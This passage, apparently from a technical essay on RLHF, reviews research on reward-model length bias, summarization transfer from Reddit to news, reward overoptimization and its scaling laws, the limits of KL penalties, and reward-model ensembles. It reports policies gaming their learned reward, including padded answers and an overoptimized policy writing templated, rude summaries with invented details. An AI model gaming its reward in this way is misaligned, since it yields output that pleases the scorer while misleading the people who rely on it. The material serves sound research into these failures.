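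Repeating the title adds length but no information. The smaller reward model usually scored a single title higher than a repeated one, but the larger model did so only 58.4% of the time. The larger model did better in the role and shuffling tests, where length stays the same. Greater size therefore improved how the model judged a summary's content but did not make it more resistant to padding.

The added question tests whether the reward model learned from the data to favor summaries that ask for advice. Relationship posts dominate the dataset and often ask for advice, so a good summary of one may well end with a question, but such a request does not belong in a summary of an embarrassing story from r/tifu. The smaller model gave the version with the irrelevant question the higher score about two thirds of the time, and the larger model did so about a quarter of the time.

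The last two rows also suggest that length affected the choice. Adding the post's third sentence to the first two made the larger reward model 17 points less likely to choose the reference. But the third sentence sometimes contains useful information, and the team doesn't report which summary people chose in any of these constructed pairs. The test relies on the researchers' own judgment of which summary is better, which is hard to dispute for a repeated title but less certain for a Reddit user's own summary.

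*reWordBench* (2025) tested reward models by altering their inputs in small ways that preserved the meaning or the correct ranking. These changes easily degraded the performance of all the top models on a standard benchmark. A reward model can therefore respond to important changes, as OpenAI's did, and still respond to changes that should make no difference.

### The bias toward longer summaries

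When an edit made a summary both better and shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.2% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 66.0% of the time. When an edit made a summary better and longer, the two rates were almost equal. Stiennon and colleagues concluded that their reward models were biased toward longer summaries.

In OpenAI's labels, length was a real though weak sign of quality, so a reward model trained on them could learn to favour longer summaries. Huang and colleagues found that the median preferred summary in OpenAI's published comparisons has 32 tokens and the median rejected one has 30. The averages in the table also imply that about three quarters of the edits made to improve a summary lengthened it, presumably because labelers often had to add something that was missing.

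On ordinary pairs, the reward model does not seem to have given too much weight to length as a sign of quality. It chose the longer of two summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised baseline 60.3% of the time, compared with 56.9% for labelers. But labelers' random mistakes pull their figure toward 50%. They agreed with each other on 70.8% of these pairs, so by the simple model each was right about 82% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated to length, the longer summary was the better one in about 61% of pairs, which is very close to the reward model's 60.3%.

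The edits are better evidence of bias because the shorter summary in each pair is the better one. A reward model that uses length as a shortcut can do well on ordinary pairs and still fail on these. The ten-point gap may understate the bias, since random mistakes also lowered the human score. The set of edits was small, though, and the paper gives no margins of error for it.

OpenAI's limit of 48 tokens left the policy little room to exploit the reward model's bias toward longer summaries, and people still preferred its summaries to the references after an adjustment for length. Later projects trained models to write much longer answers.

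### Length as a substitute for quality

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of such training came from longer outputs. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: WebGPT (people's choices between long answers to questions), Stack (votes on answers to technical questions) and RLCD (automatically generated dialogue).

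| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

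The preference for length was about as weak in WebGPT as in OpenAI's summaries, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after PPO. On WebGPT, almost none of the gain in reward remained.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to answers of a chosen length. The policy trained on this formula won about as often as the one trained on the learned reward. Language models judged the answers and may favour length themselves, but this does not fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the length-only policy wrote 118 tokens on average, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. The length-only policy also did worse without the KL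 penalty, so they suggest that the penalty pushed it to write more descriptive text instead of padding.

They traced the bias to how reward models learn. On most training pairs, their reward models never became confident about either answer. The pairs where they did become confident mostly followed the rule that longer is better, and in most of their confident mistakes, the models chose the longer answer. A few easy examples may therefore have taught the models to rely on length.

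Balancing the data, so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, had mixed results. On WebGPT it removed the correlation between reward and length but cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD most of the correlation remained. On Stack the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than its starting model, and the judges preferred its answers to ordinary PPO's 57% of the time.

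None of these experiments used TL;DR, so their results don't establish what happened in OpenAI's experiments. They do show that a weak preference for length in the labels can become the main thing a policy learns.

### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Newer reward models still have the problem, though not always in the same direction. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a modern version of OpenAI's edit test. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness, then rewrote them again without it, so that both versions had been rewritten. Preference models chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, their choices conflicted with the majority of three people in 39.4% of cases. Further training on pairs in which the exaggerated version was labeled as worse reduced the average conflict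 to 32.5%.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where a longer answer can be just as correct. Each model scored a wrong answer of about 184 words against a correct one of either 171 or 477 words. An older model scored the correct answer higher more often when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, more often scored the wrong answer higher when the correct one was long.

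Researchers now try to correct for length together with other surface features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also covers paragraph breaks and exclamation marks, and *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test of 1,000 pairs of responses in which people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted one.

Correcting one feature can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning and subtracted reward for every token it wrote. The answers became shorter, but they also sounded more confident and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the length penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

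Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a bias has been removed or has moved to another feature. A policy trained on the corrected reward may write quite different answers from those in the test set. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to determine which had happened. They recommend optimizing at least two models against the corrected reward and measuring length, confidence and flattery in the resulting answers.

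## From Reddit to news without news training

To find out whether the 2020 models had learned only to summarize Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues had them summarize CNN/DM news articles. Labelers scored the results from 1 to 7 on the same four scales as the Reddit summaries.

### How the test worked

OpenAI notes that the models had seen news articles during pretraining. But the transferred models had not been trained on news summaries or human judgments of news, so anything they had learned from feedback came from Reddit. The news articles were also more than twice as long as the Reddit posts and written in a very different style.

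On Reddit, the model's input gave the subreddit, the title and the post, followed by "TL;DR:". For news, the team supplied only the article, followed by "TL;DR:". The team kept the 512-token limit from the Reddit training and cut longer articles at a line break, so the transferred models probably received just the opening of many articles. They could not summarize anything after the cut, but the harm was limited because news articles usually put the main facts first. For comparison, the team trained another 6.7-billion-parameter model, which could accept 1,999 tokens, to imitate the CNN/DM reference summaries.

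The untuned models, which had only been pretrained, also had room for 1,999 tokens. The team filled the leftover space with example articles and good summaries of them. This gave the untuned models news summaries to imitate, which the Reddit-trained models did not have.

Labelers scored the news summaries instead of choosing between pairs because the summaries differed so much in length. The transferred models wrote about half as many tokens as the models trained on news, so a direct choice would have depended heavily on which length a labeler preferred. The instructions were nearly the same as for Reddit, except that labelers were told to put less weight on flow and on whether the summary served the same purpose as the article. The team lowercased all the summaries and then restored capitals by rule, because some systems' output had lost its original capitalization.

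### What feedback added

| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Average quality | Rise in quality per 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only, 1.3B | 141 | 4.11 | 0.63 |
| Supervised on Reddit, 1.3B | 138 | 4.26 | 0.68 |
| Human feedback on Reddit, 1.3B | 166 | 4.86 | 1.28 |
| Pretrained only, 6.7B | 142 | 4.60 | 0.30 |
| Supervised on Reddit, 6.7B | 127 | 4.41 | 0.38 |
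| Human feedback on Reddit, 6.7B | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 |
| Supervised on news, 6.7B | 300 | 5.40 | 0.37 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 |
| T5, fine-tuned on news | 316 | 5.92 | 0.30 |
| Lead-3 | 475 | 6.23 | 0.34 |

Training the larger model to imitate Reddit summaries did not improve its news summaries. It scored 4.41, slightly below the untuned model's 4.60, though the untuned model had the advantage of being given examples. At the smaller size, the model trained on Reddit summaries scored slightly higher than the untuned one.

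Human feedback raised the score by 0.84 points at 6.7 billion parameters and by 0.60 at 1.3 billion. This is the fairest comparison in the test, because the supervised and human-feedback models of each size had the same pretraining, the same Reddit summaries to imitate and the same 512-token limit. The smaller human-feedback model also outscored two larger models trained without feedback, one fine-tuned on Reddit summaries and one not fine-tuned at all.

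Length accounts for somewhere between a fifth and a half of the improvement. The larger human-feedback model wrote summaries 48 characters longer than those of its supervised baseline. That extra length would add 0.18 points at the baseline's rate of 0.38 points per 100 characters, or 0.42 points at the human-feedback model's rate of 0.87.

Copying from the articles doesn't explain the human-feedback models' performance on news. Measured by word pairs, the larger model's summaries overlapped with the articles by 51.2%, compared with 56.9% for its baseline and 76.2% for the untuned model. The smaller model did copy more than its baseline, 64.8% against 59.5%. The human-feedback models also had higher ROUGE scores than the supervised models on news, although their scores had been slightly lower on Reddit.

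One of the randomly chosen articles in the paper is about a family who were removed from a flight leaving Israel and met by police. Their 19-month-old daughter had become upset when the crew asked that she sit on her parents' lap. The untuned 6.7-billion-parameter model wrote that a son had refused to wear a seatbelt and that the family needed a doctor's note, and its summary scored 2 overall. The supervised Reddit model described the removal correctly but left out the accusation that the girl had caused a security breach, and scored 4. The larger human-feedback model included the accusation, the parents' account and the airline's defence, and scored 6. The smaller human-feedback model scored 3 because it presented the airline's defence of its conduct as a finding that the removal had been justified.

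The other article is about a Dutch company that hired pole-dancing robots for an event in London. Both human-feedback models reported this and got a 5. The reference summary got a 3. It said the robots were made of old car parts and had cameras for heads, but never mentioned the event. The model trained to imitate such references got a 4. It also described the car parts and left out the event, so in this case, at least, it learned a fault of the news summaries it was trained on.

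### Whether the model beat the references

Stiennon and colleagues describe the news summaries as "nearly as good as the human reference", which fits the average scores of 5.25 for the model and 5.54 for the references. In its public account, OpenAI makes a stronger claim, based on scores adjusted for length, that labelers rated the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries higher than the references.

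Like the adjustment for lead-3, this one uses a separate regression line for each source of summaries. Extending the human-feedback model's line to the references' average length gives

5.25 + 0.87 × (314 − 175)/100 = 6.46

This would put the model almost a full point above the references and even above lead-3. But the standard deviation of the model's summary lengths was only 30 characters, so 314 characters is 4.6 standard deviations above its average. The model had written almost no summaries near that length, so the ratings don't directly measure how good one would be.

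The same method produces implausible results elsewhere. The smaller human-feedback model's line is steeper and reaches 6.75 at 314 characters, which is higher than the larger model's score at that length. At lead-3's average of 475 characters, the larger model would score 7.86 on a scale that ends at 7.

Comparing the sources is safer at lengths close to those of the human-feedback model's summaries. The table applies each source's own line at 175 characters, the model's average, and at 205, one standard deviation longer. The last column shows how much the comparison changes at the references' length.

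| Source | Estimated quality at 175 characters | At 205 | At 314 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback on Reddit, 6.7B | 5.25 | 5.51 | 6.46 |
| Supervised on news, 6.7B | 4.94 | 5.05 | 5.45 |
| Reference summaries | 5.35 | 5.39 | 5.54 |
| T5, fine-tuned on news | 5.50 | 5.59 | 5.91 |

The references score 0.10 points higher than the model's summaries at 175 characters and 0.12 lower at 205, and the lines cross at about 188. These gaps are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for the average scores or the slopes. So the model's short summaries were about as good as references of similar length, and they came close to T5's, as the paper also says. They seem to have been better than short summaries from the model trained on news.

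A version of the model that wrote longer summaries might still have beaten the references. To match them at 314 characters, it would have to gain 0.21 points per 100 characters. T5, lead-3 and the model supervised on news all gained between 0.30 and 0.37, and their summaries were about that length or longer. OpenAI's claim is therefore plausible, but nobody trained or tested such a version. These gains show only that each source's longer summaries tended to get higher ratings. Adding text to a given summary might not improve it, especially if the model could read only 512 tokens of the article.

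Beating these references would in any case be a modest achievement, since an article's first three sentences already did so.

### The reward model on news

The team also tested whether the reward model could judge news summaries, using pairs sampled at a temperature of 0.3 from the 6.7-billion-parameter model supervised on CNN/DM. The reward model had been trained on Reddit summaries, which were much shorter and covered different subjects. The table shows how often each predictor agreed with a labeler, with one standard error.

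| Predictor | Agreement with a labeler |
|---|---|
| Majority of at least three other labelers | 74.5% ± 6.8 |
| Another labeler | 66.9% ± 4.3 |
| Reward model, 6.7B | 66.5% ± 1.3 |
| Reward model, 1.3B | 64.8% ± 1.4 |
| Greater length | 62.4% ± 1.4 |
| Higher ROUGE | 55.2% ± 1.4 |
| More copying from the article | 49.6% ± 1.4 |
| Higher probability under the 6.7B supervised baseline | 47.6% ± 1.4 |

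The larger reward model again did about as well as a second labeler, although the labelers' figure is quite uncertain. The paper's main text gives 62.4% for the smaller model, but its appendix gives 64.8%. The 62.4% probably comes from the wrong column, since it is the appendix's figure for length.

Always choosing the longer summary worked much better on news than on Reddit. The larger reward model beat this rule by only four points and chose the longer summary in 64.7% of pairs, so its known bias toward length might seem to explain most of its success.

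The reward model appears to have recognized qualities besides length that labelers cared about. If the reward model and the labelers had shared only a tendency to prefer longer summaries, they would both have chosen the longer one in 0.647 × 0.624, or 40%, of pairs, and both have chosen the shorter one in 0.353 × 0.376, or 13%. They would then have agreed on about 54% of pairs, but they actually agreed on 66.5%. Still, always choosing the longer summary would have been only a few points less accurate than using the reward model.

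Two scores that are similarly accurate on existing summaries are not necessarily equally good training targets. A policy that maximized length would soon write padded summaries, and length would then no longer be a sign of quality.

### Later tests of the same transfer

OpenAI concluded that its models had learned "something more general about how to summarize text". The results support this for a change from personal stories to news, but little else changed. The models still wrote short English summaries, and labelers from the same workforce judged them by nearly the same standard. The test could not show, for example, whether feedback on summaries would improve a model's answers to questions or carry over to texts that labelers could not easily check.

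In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the experiment also did not isolate the part of the training that made the models generalize. They noted that almost all other work on RLHF had tested models only on the kind of input they were trained on. Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using OpenAI's Reddit posts and comparisons and the same β of 0.05. GPT-4 judged the model's summaries against the reference summaries.

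Reinforcement learning beat imitation on both Reddit and news. Across experiments that also covered following instructions, its advantage was clearest when the new inputs differed most from the training data. The result was less simple for the drop in each model's performance on new inputs than for the performance itself.

Kirk and colleagues also found that models trained by reinforcement learning gave much less varied outputs than models trained by imitation, a drawback OpenAI had not measured on news. They sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs and compared their wording, meaning and logical consistency. The reduced variety matters little to someone who needs one good summary of an article, but it would matter if they wanted several ideas for a story.

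*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports a more recent repetition. The table gives its results for Llama 3.1 8B, as judged by GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. GRPO is a later reinforcement-learning algorithm that does not use PPO's value function. It samples a group of outputs for the same input and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

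| Training, all on Reddit | Preferred to the reference on Reddit | Preferred to the reference on news |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 45% | 16% |
| Imitation | 60% | 36% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 90% | 58% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 63% | 59% |
| Imitation, then PPO | 44% | 60% |

Learning from Reddit preferences raised the win rate on news by more than 20 points with all three methods, which agrees with OpenAI's result. Imitating Reddit summaries also helped considerably, unlike in 2020.

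The methods differed mainly on Reddit. DPO did extremely well there but scored 32 points lower on news. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this drop to DPO's fixed set of comparisons, from which it can keep learning features peculiar to Reddit. The two reinforcement-learning methods instead train on the model's latest summaries.

A small drop from one kind of text to another can also result from poor performance on the first. PPO did better on news than on Reddit partly because it had lowered the model's win rate on Reddit from 60% to 44%. Karouzos and colleagues think the unstable training made the model forget some of what it had learned by imitation. OpenAI's human-feedback models improved on both kinds of text, so forgetting cannot explain their success. The results differed for a second model, OLMo 3 7B, which did almost equally well on Reddit and news before any fine-tuning. In some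 setups, DPO then created a gap of 20 to 30 points.

Training on news still helped much more than transfer from Reddit. Karouzos and colleagues had a larger model write news summaries and trained Llama to imitate them, which raised its win rate on news to 83%. Imitating the larger model's summaries of Reddit posts raised it only to 44%, so most of the benefit came from the subject and not from better writing. A tenth of the news examples worked just as well. The drawback was repetitive summaries. About 10% of the summaries from a model trained on the synthetic news preferences followed a template that began "The article discusses", compared with about 0.2% of the human references, and the judge did not seem to penalize this.

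How well a model seems to transfer can also depend on the judge's standard. In another experiment, Karouzos and colleagues trained models on preferences from a Reddit forum for engineers and tested them on one for cooks. A general judge found almost no loss. When they told the judge to penalize answers in the wrong style, the DPO model's win rate fell from 61% to 58%, because it had answered cooking questions in an engineer's style. OpenAI's labelers might have overlooked a similar mismatch in 2020, since their instructions for news put less weight on whether a summary served the article's purpose.

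*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studies strong models that learn preferences from a weaker model's labels, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Some of these reward models did well on data like their training data but failed on other sets of preferences. The study found evidence that training had pulled the strong model toward features specific to the original data. OpenAI's reward model did not fail this way on news, but its labels came from people who could read everything they were judging.

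## What happened when the reward model was optimized too far

In the tests described so far, the reward model ranked existing summaries. Training a policy is a harder test of the reward model, because the policy keeps writing new summaries and learns to repeat whatever raises its score, including anything the reward model overrates. Stiennon and colleagues therefore measured how far a policy could raise its score before people began to like its summaries less. Researchers call this decline overoptimization. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

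### Turning down the penalty

The team used PPO to train policies against one fixed reward model, using a different value of β, the weight of the KL penalty, for each. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. The reward model was an earlier version with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 47,000 comparisons, roughly three quarters of the final number.

The reward model's scores also predict how often each policy should win these comparisons. Under light optimization, labelers' preference for the summaries rose, as predicted. With more optimization, the predicted preference kept rising, but the actual preference fell behind and then declined. Eventually the scores became anti-correlated with human preferences.

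OpenAI reports that the best samples had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the reference summaries. If they had been as good as the top 1% of summaries written by Reddit users, labelers would have preferred them to nearly every reference, allowing for some noise in their choices. Yet labelers preferred the final model of this size, which had a better reward model, in only 61% of comparisons. The predicted rewards were probably too high even for the best policies.

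The table places the policies on one scale. All of them learned by PPO, so their distances are comparable.

| Policy | β | Distance from its supervised baseline, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| The only PPO policy in the earlier reward model's training data | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| Trained against the earlier reward model | 0.10 | 3.8 |
| Trained against the earlier reward model | 0.07 | 9.4 |
| Trained against the earlier reward model | 0.05 | 19.0 |
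| Final human-feedback model, 6.7B | 0.05 | 14 |
| Final human-feedback model, 1.3B | 0.05 | 18 |
| Overoptimized policy | not reported | 250 |

### What the overoptimized policy wrote

The paper includes eight summaries by the 250-nat policy, and all follow nearly the same template. They start with someone behaving badly or putting something off, usually despite an attempted compromise, followed by three question marks, a remark that this is "negatively effecting" various parts of life, and a rude plea for help. Six of the eight contain "stubbornly", and four contain the misspelling "postponees".

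In one of the posts, an athletic 28-year-old man in San Jose says he has always wanted to do gymnastics and asks whether it is too late to start. A normal human-feedback summary reports his wish and his question, though it oddly suggests that living in San Jose might be the obstacle. The overoptimized summary claims he keeps putting the hobby off for logistical reasons and that his fitness is suffering. It ends with "want change this dumbass shitty ass policy pls".

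Stiennon and colleagues observe that these summaries still give the rough gist of the posts. The man's age and the gymnastics are right, but his excuses are invented. In another case, the reference describes a girlfriend who is secretive about her use of social networks, while the policy's summary describes her as snooping. The policy kept each post's subject but made it into a story about somebody's unreasonable behaviour.

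The template may come from the training data. Most of the posts are about relationships, and a good summary of one often covers who is causing the trouble, what the writer has tried, how the problem affects them and what advice they want, all of which have a place in the template. Even the final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model usually favoured the irrelevant "What should I do?" in the test described earlier, and the pleas may have raised scores for the same reason. But nobody tested which phrases raised the scores, and the swearing and misspellings may just be accidents in how the reward model scored text that no labeler had judged.

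### Why the scores failed

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the reward model had limited capacity and was trained on only a small number of comparisons from a fairly narrow range of summaries. About 81% of the comparisons involved only reference summaries and supervised baselines. About 2,600 (5.5%) included a summary by a PPO policy, and that policy had moved only 1.8 nats. The best-of-N summaries were chosen from at most 63 candidates. Labelers had therefore not judged any summaries like those the 250-nat policy produced.

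A reward model can be accurate on ordinary summaries and still score some strange ones far too highly. The supervised baseline almost never writes these, so labelers don't see them and nothing corrects their scores. The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy from writing them.

Suppose the baseline is a billion times less likely to write a certain strange summary than an ordinary one. By the exact solution given earlier, the ideal policy is equally likely to write either if the strange summary scores 20.7β higher, where 20.7 is the natural logarithm of a billion. The table shows how large the reward model's error has to be for this to happen at different settings.

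| β | Extra score that makes the strange summary as likely as the ordinary one |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 7.3 |
| 0.10 | 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 |

An error of 7.3 points would be extremely unusual, since it corresponds to predicted odds of about 1,400 to 1, but an error of 0.2 points is common. As β is lowered, smaller errors in the reward model are therefore enough to mislead the policy.

PPO learns only from summaries that the policy writes, so it can reach a one-in-a-billion summary only gradually. If a plea for help slightly raises the score, pleas become more common, and the policy produces more variations on them, some of which score higher still. Each step increases the reward, and no new human judgments arrive during the run to correct the trend.

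### ROUGE failed sooner

Automatic metrics that aren't trained can be overoptimized too. To compare ROUGE with its reward models, the team used best-of-N sampling, which generates several summaries of a post and picks the one with the highest score. It drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised baseline and scored them with ROUGE, both final reward models and an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model. Best-of-N depends only on how each metric ranks the summaries, so the different scales of ROUGE and the reward models don't affect the comparison.

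Summaries optimized for ROUGE reached their best quality sooner than those optimized for any of the reward models, and labelers liked them substantially less at that peak. With further selection, their quality also appeared to drop much faster.

ROUGE did worse even though it compared each candidate with the author's own summary, while the reward models scored candidates from the post alone. Getting closer to this reference summary is a limited way to improve, because even an identical candidate could win only half of its comparisons with the reference.

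This test involved much milder optimization than the PPO experiment. By the formula given earlier, picking the best of 2,048 summaries moves only about 6.6 nats from the baseline, and the supervised model itself wrote all of them. Stiennon and colleagues note that earlier summarization research also found that optimizing ROUGE does not consistently improve quality, and that learned rewards had failed similarly in robotics.

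### The warning from 2017

OpenAI had reason to expect this problem. Christiano and colleagues had warned that training a reward predictor offline can lead to "bizarre behavior", after an agent trained this way played endless rallies in Pong. They advised collecting feedback throughout training, which they found kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

The 2020 project only partly followed this advice. It collected new labels between training runs but kept the reward model fixed during each run. Its successful policies show that a fixed reward model can work if the policy doesn't move too far, but the 250-nat policy shows that the earlier warning still applied when it did.

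The 2020 summarization policies started from a model that already wrote readable summaries, so a KL penalty could protect them by keeping them close to that model while training against the reward model improved their summaries. The 2017 agents learned from scratch, so they had no competent starting policy for a penalty to keep them near.

The batches provided a second protection, because the final reward model's data include about 12,000 comparisons with summaries from the three policies trained against the earlier reward model, at distances of 3.8 to 19.0 nats. Labelers had therefore judged summaries from policies about as heavily optimized as the final ones. This made the final reward model's training data far more relevant than the earlier model's, in which the only PPO summaries came from a policy that had hardly moved. The final scores could still be unreliable, because a policy trained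 against a new reward model may move in a different direction.

The team did not test how much this helped. It published the full experiment for one early reward model and one task, and did not fit a formula to predict where the decline would begin with a larger reward model or more labels. Measuring that with people would have required judgments of many policies for every combination of reward model size and number of labels.

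### Replacing people with a larger reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI made such measurements affordable by replacing human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the true quality of an answer. They used its choices between pairs of answers to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model as often as they liked.

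The task was to follow many kinds of written instructions, using the same prompts as InstructGPT. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers kept 10% of them for testing. The model always chose the answer it scored higher, so the labels had none of the random disagreement found among people. The researchers set the starting policy's average score to zero.

Gold scores rose and then fell, as human preferences had in 2020. Gao and colleagues fitted the curves with one formula for each method and measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficients are written as a and b below because β already stands for the penalty weight.

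Best-of-N: gold score = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a describes how quickly optimization improves the answers at first, and b describes how strongly overoptimization lowers the score. For best-of-N, the score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

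The reinforcement-learning formula allows a rough check on the 2020 experiment. Judging by its samples, the 250-nat policy wrote worse summaries than its supervised baseline. If the formula applies to that experiment, the best policy must have been less than 250/7.4, or about 34, nats from the baseline. The final models, at 14 and 18 nats, are well within that limit. However, the formula comes from a different task and a different kind of judge, so the agreement is only suggestive.

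Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using at most 1,000 samples per prompt (about 6 nats), then confirmed that it predicted results for up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). They acknowledge that the formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the starting point, where its slope becomes infinite. They also found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own scores, which rose roughly in proportion to d but not closely enough for accurate predictions.

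### What made the decline milder

Over-optimization did less harm with larger proxy reward models. With 90,000 comparisons and a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, the coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, the coefficient a could stay the same for every size while b changed. A larger proxy therefore delayed the decline and raised the peak, but did not make the first improvements noticeably faster.

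More comparisons also helped, though the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not raise it. OpenAI's first summarization reward model had 10,790 comparisons, well above the threshold, but the threshold was found with clean labels on another task and may not apply to that model.

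Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Both reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold, so the more capable policy did not seem to find the proxy's mistakes sooner. The larger policy wrote better answers from the start and gained less from optimization. A comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence about much stronger models. The researchers warn that such models might manipulate a reward model, which theirs were too weak to do, and that their formulas might then no longer hold.

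Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement. When the researchers compared the methods by proxy score, the results looked much more alike, as they had in OpenAI's 2020 comparison. Reinforcement learning still needed a larger rise in the proxy score at first to match best-of-N, but it later reached a higher gold score.

### Noise and untested answers

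To explain the curves, Gao and colleagues used a classification of Goodhart effects that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had published in 2018. The simplest effect comes from noise. Suppose a proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, with both following a bell curve. Anyone who selects answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. The expected gain in true quality is the gain in the proxy score multiplied by

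variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the variance of the noise is half the variance of quality, two thirds of the apparent gain is real. This kind of noise makes the proxy score overstate the gain, but more optimization still leads to better answers, so the noise cannot explain why the gold score falls.

The researchers attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. They give the example of length, which may indicate quality in the training data but not in the very long answers an optimized policy can produce. They had seen policies write such answers in other experiments with the InstructGPT setup. On this account, b shrinks as the proxy grows because larger reward models are more reliable on unfamiliar answers.

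Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the benefit of fresh feedback. If training consists of k rounds, each with a new reward model and each covering an equal share of the total distance d, the predicted score is

gold score = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The extra term, b·d·log k, is the benefit of the new labels. The labels reduce the damage from untested answers but not the loss from ordinary noise, which is part of a. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be added together. The researchers expected it to fail after too many rounds and did not test it.

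It describes OpenAI's 2020 procedure only loosely. The comparisons carried over from one round to the next, but the final summarization policies started again from a supervised baseline instead of the previous round's policies, so their distances did not accumulate.

A gold model also leaves out one way human feedback can fail, which is that people may choose answers that only seem to match what they want. Gao and colleagues give the robot hand of 2017 as an example, and the copied summaries of 2019 may be another. In this experiment the gold model's choices are correct by definition, so the only possible error is a proxy that predicts them badly. The researchers reported visually similar results on the question-answering project WebGPT, but they had not otherwise confirmed their findings outside the InstructGPT setup.

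### Doubts about the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their runs because a separate test had suggested that it helped little. In that test, they trained several 1.2-billion-parameter policies with different penalties, using a proxy of the same size. The gold score depended only on how far a policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, which affected the gold score in the same way as stopping training earlier.

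The penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at any given distance, but the gold score did not measurably improve, so the gap between the two widened. A team that watched only the proxy score would have concluded that the penalty was helping.

The result counts against the idea that a penalty leads to better answers than stopping optimization at the right point. The penalty can still be useful, since stopping at that point prevents overoptimization. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move from the most recent policy, which slows the overall drift even without a penalty on distance from the starting model. This limit appeared to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and the researchers did not know why.

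OpenAI's 2020 experiment cannot settle the question because it produced each distance by changing β. It did not compare a policy held at 18 nats by a penalty with one whose training was stopped at that distance.

The KL divergence has another weakness as a safeguard. Gao and colleagues point out that a small but well-targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially at little cost in KL divergence, while a large change may have no effect on quality at all. A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a policy behaves exactly like its baseline on 99% of occasions, and on the other 1% writes something terrible that the baseline would write with a probability of only e^(−100). The divergence is about

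0.01 × log(0.01/e^(−100)) ≈ 0.95 nats

less a very small correction for the other 99%. That is half the distance of the most cautious PPO policy in the table above. Because the KL divergence is an average, a low value doesn't rule out rare and extreme failures. It limits them only if the reward for such failures is too small to justify their share of the penalty.

### Several reward models instead of one

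If one reward model gives a strange answer a high score by accident, another may not. The 2017 project already relied on this to some extent. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and gave the agent their average score. They also asked people about the clips on which the predictors disagreed most, although this made the results worse on some tasks.

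Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether disagreement could protect a language model during optimization. They usually trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the order of the data and the random starting values of the layer that outputs the score. They then combined the five scores in three ways:

- The mean uses the average score.
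- Worst-case optimization uses the lowest of the five.
- Uncertainty-weighted optimization takes the average and subtracts the variance of the scores multiplied by a number λ, so that answers on which the models disagree lose reward.

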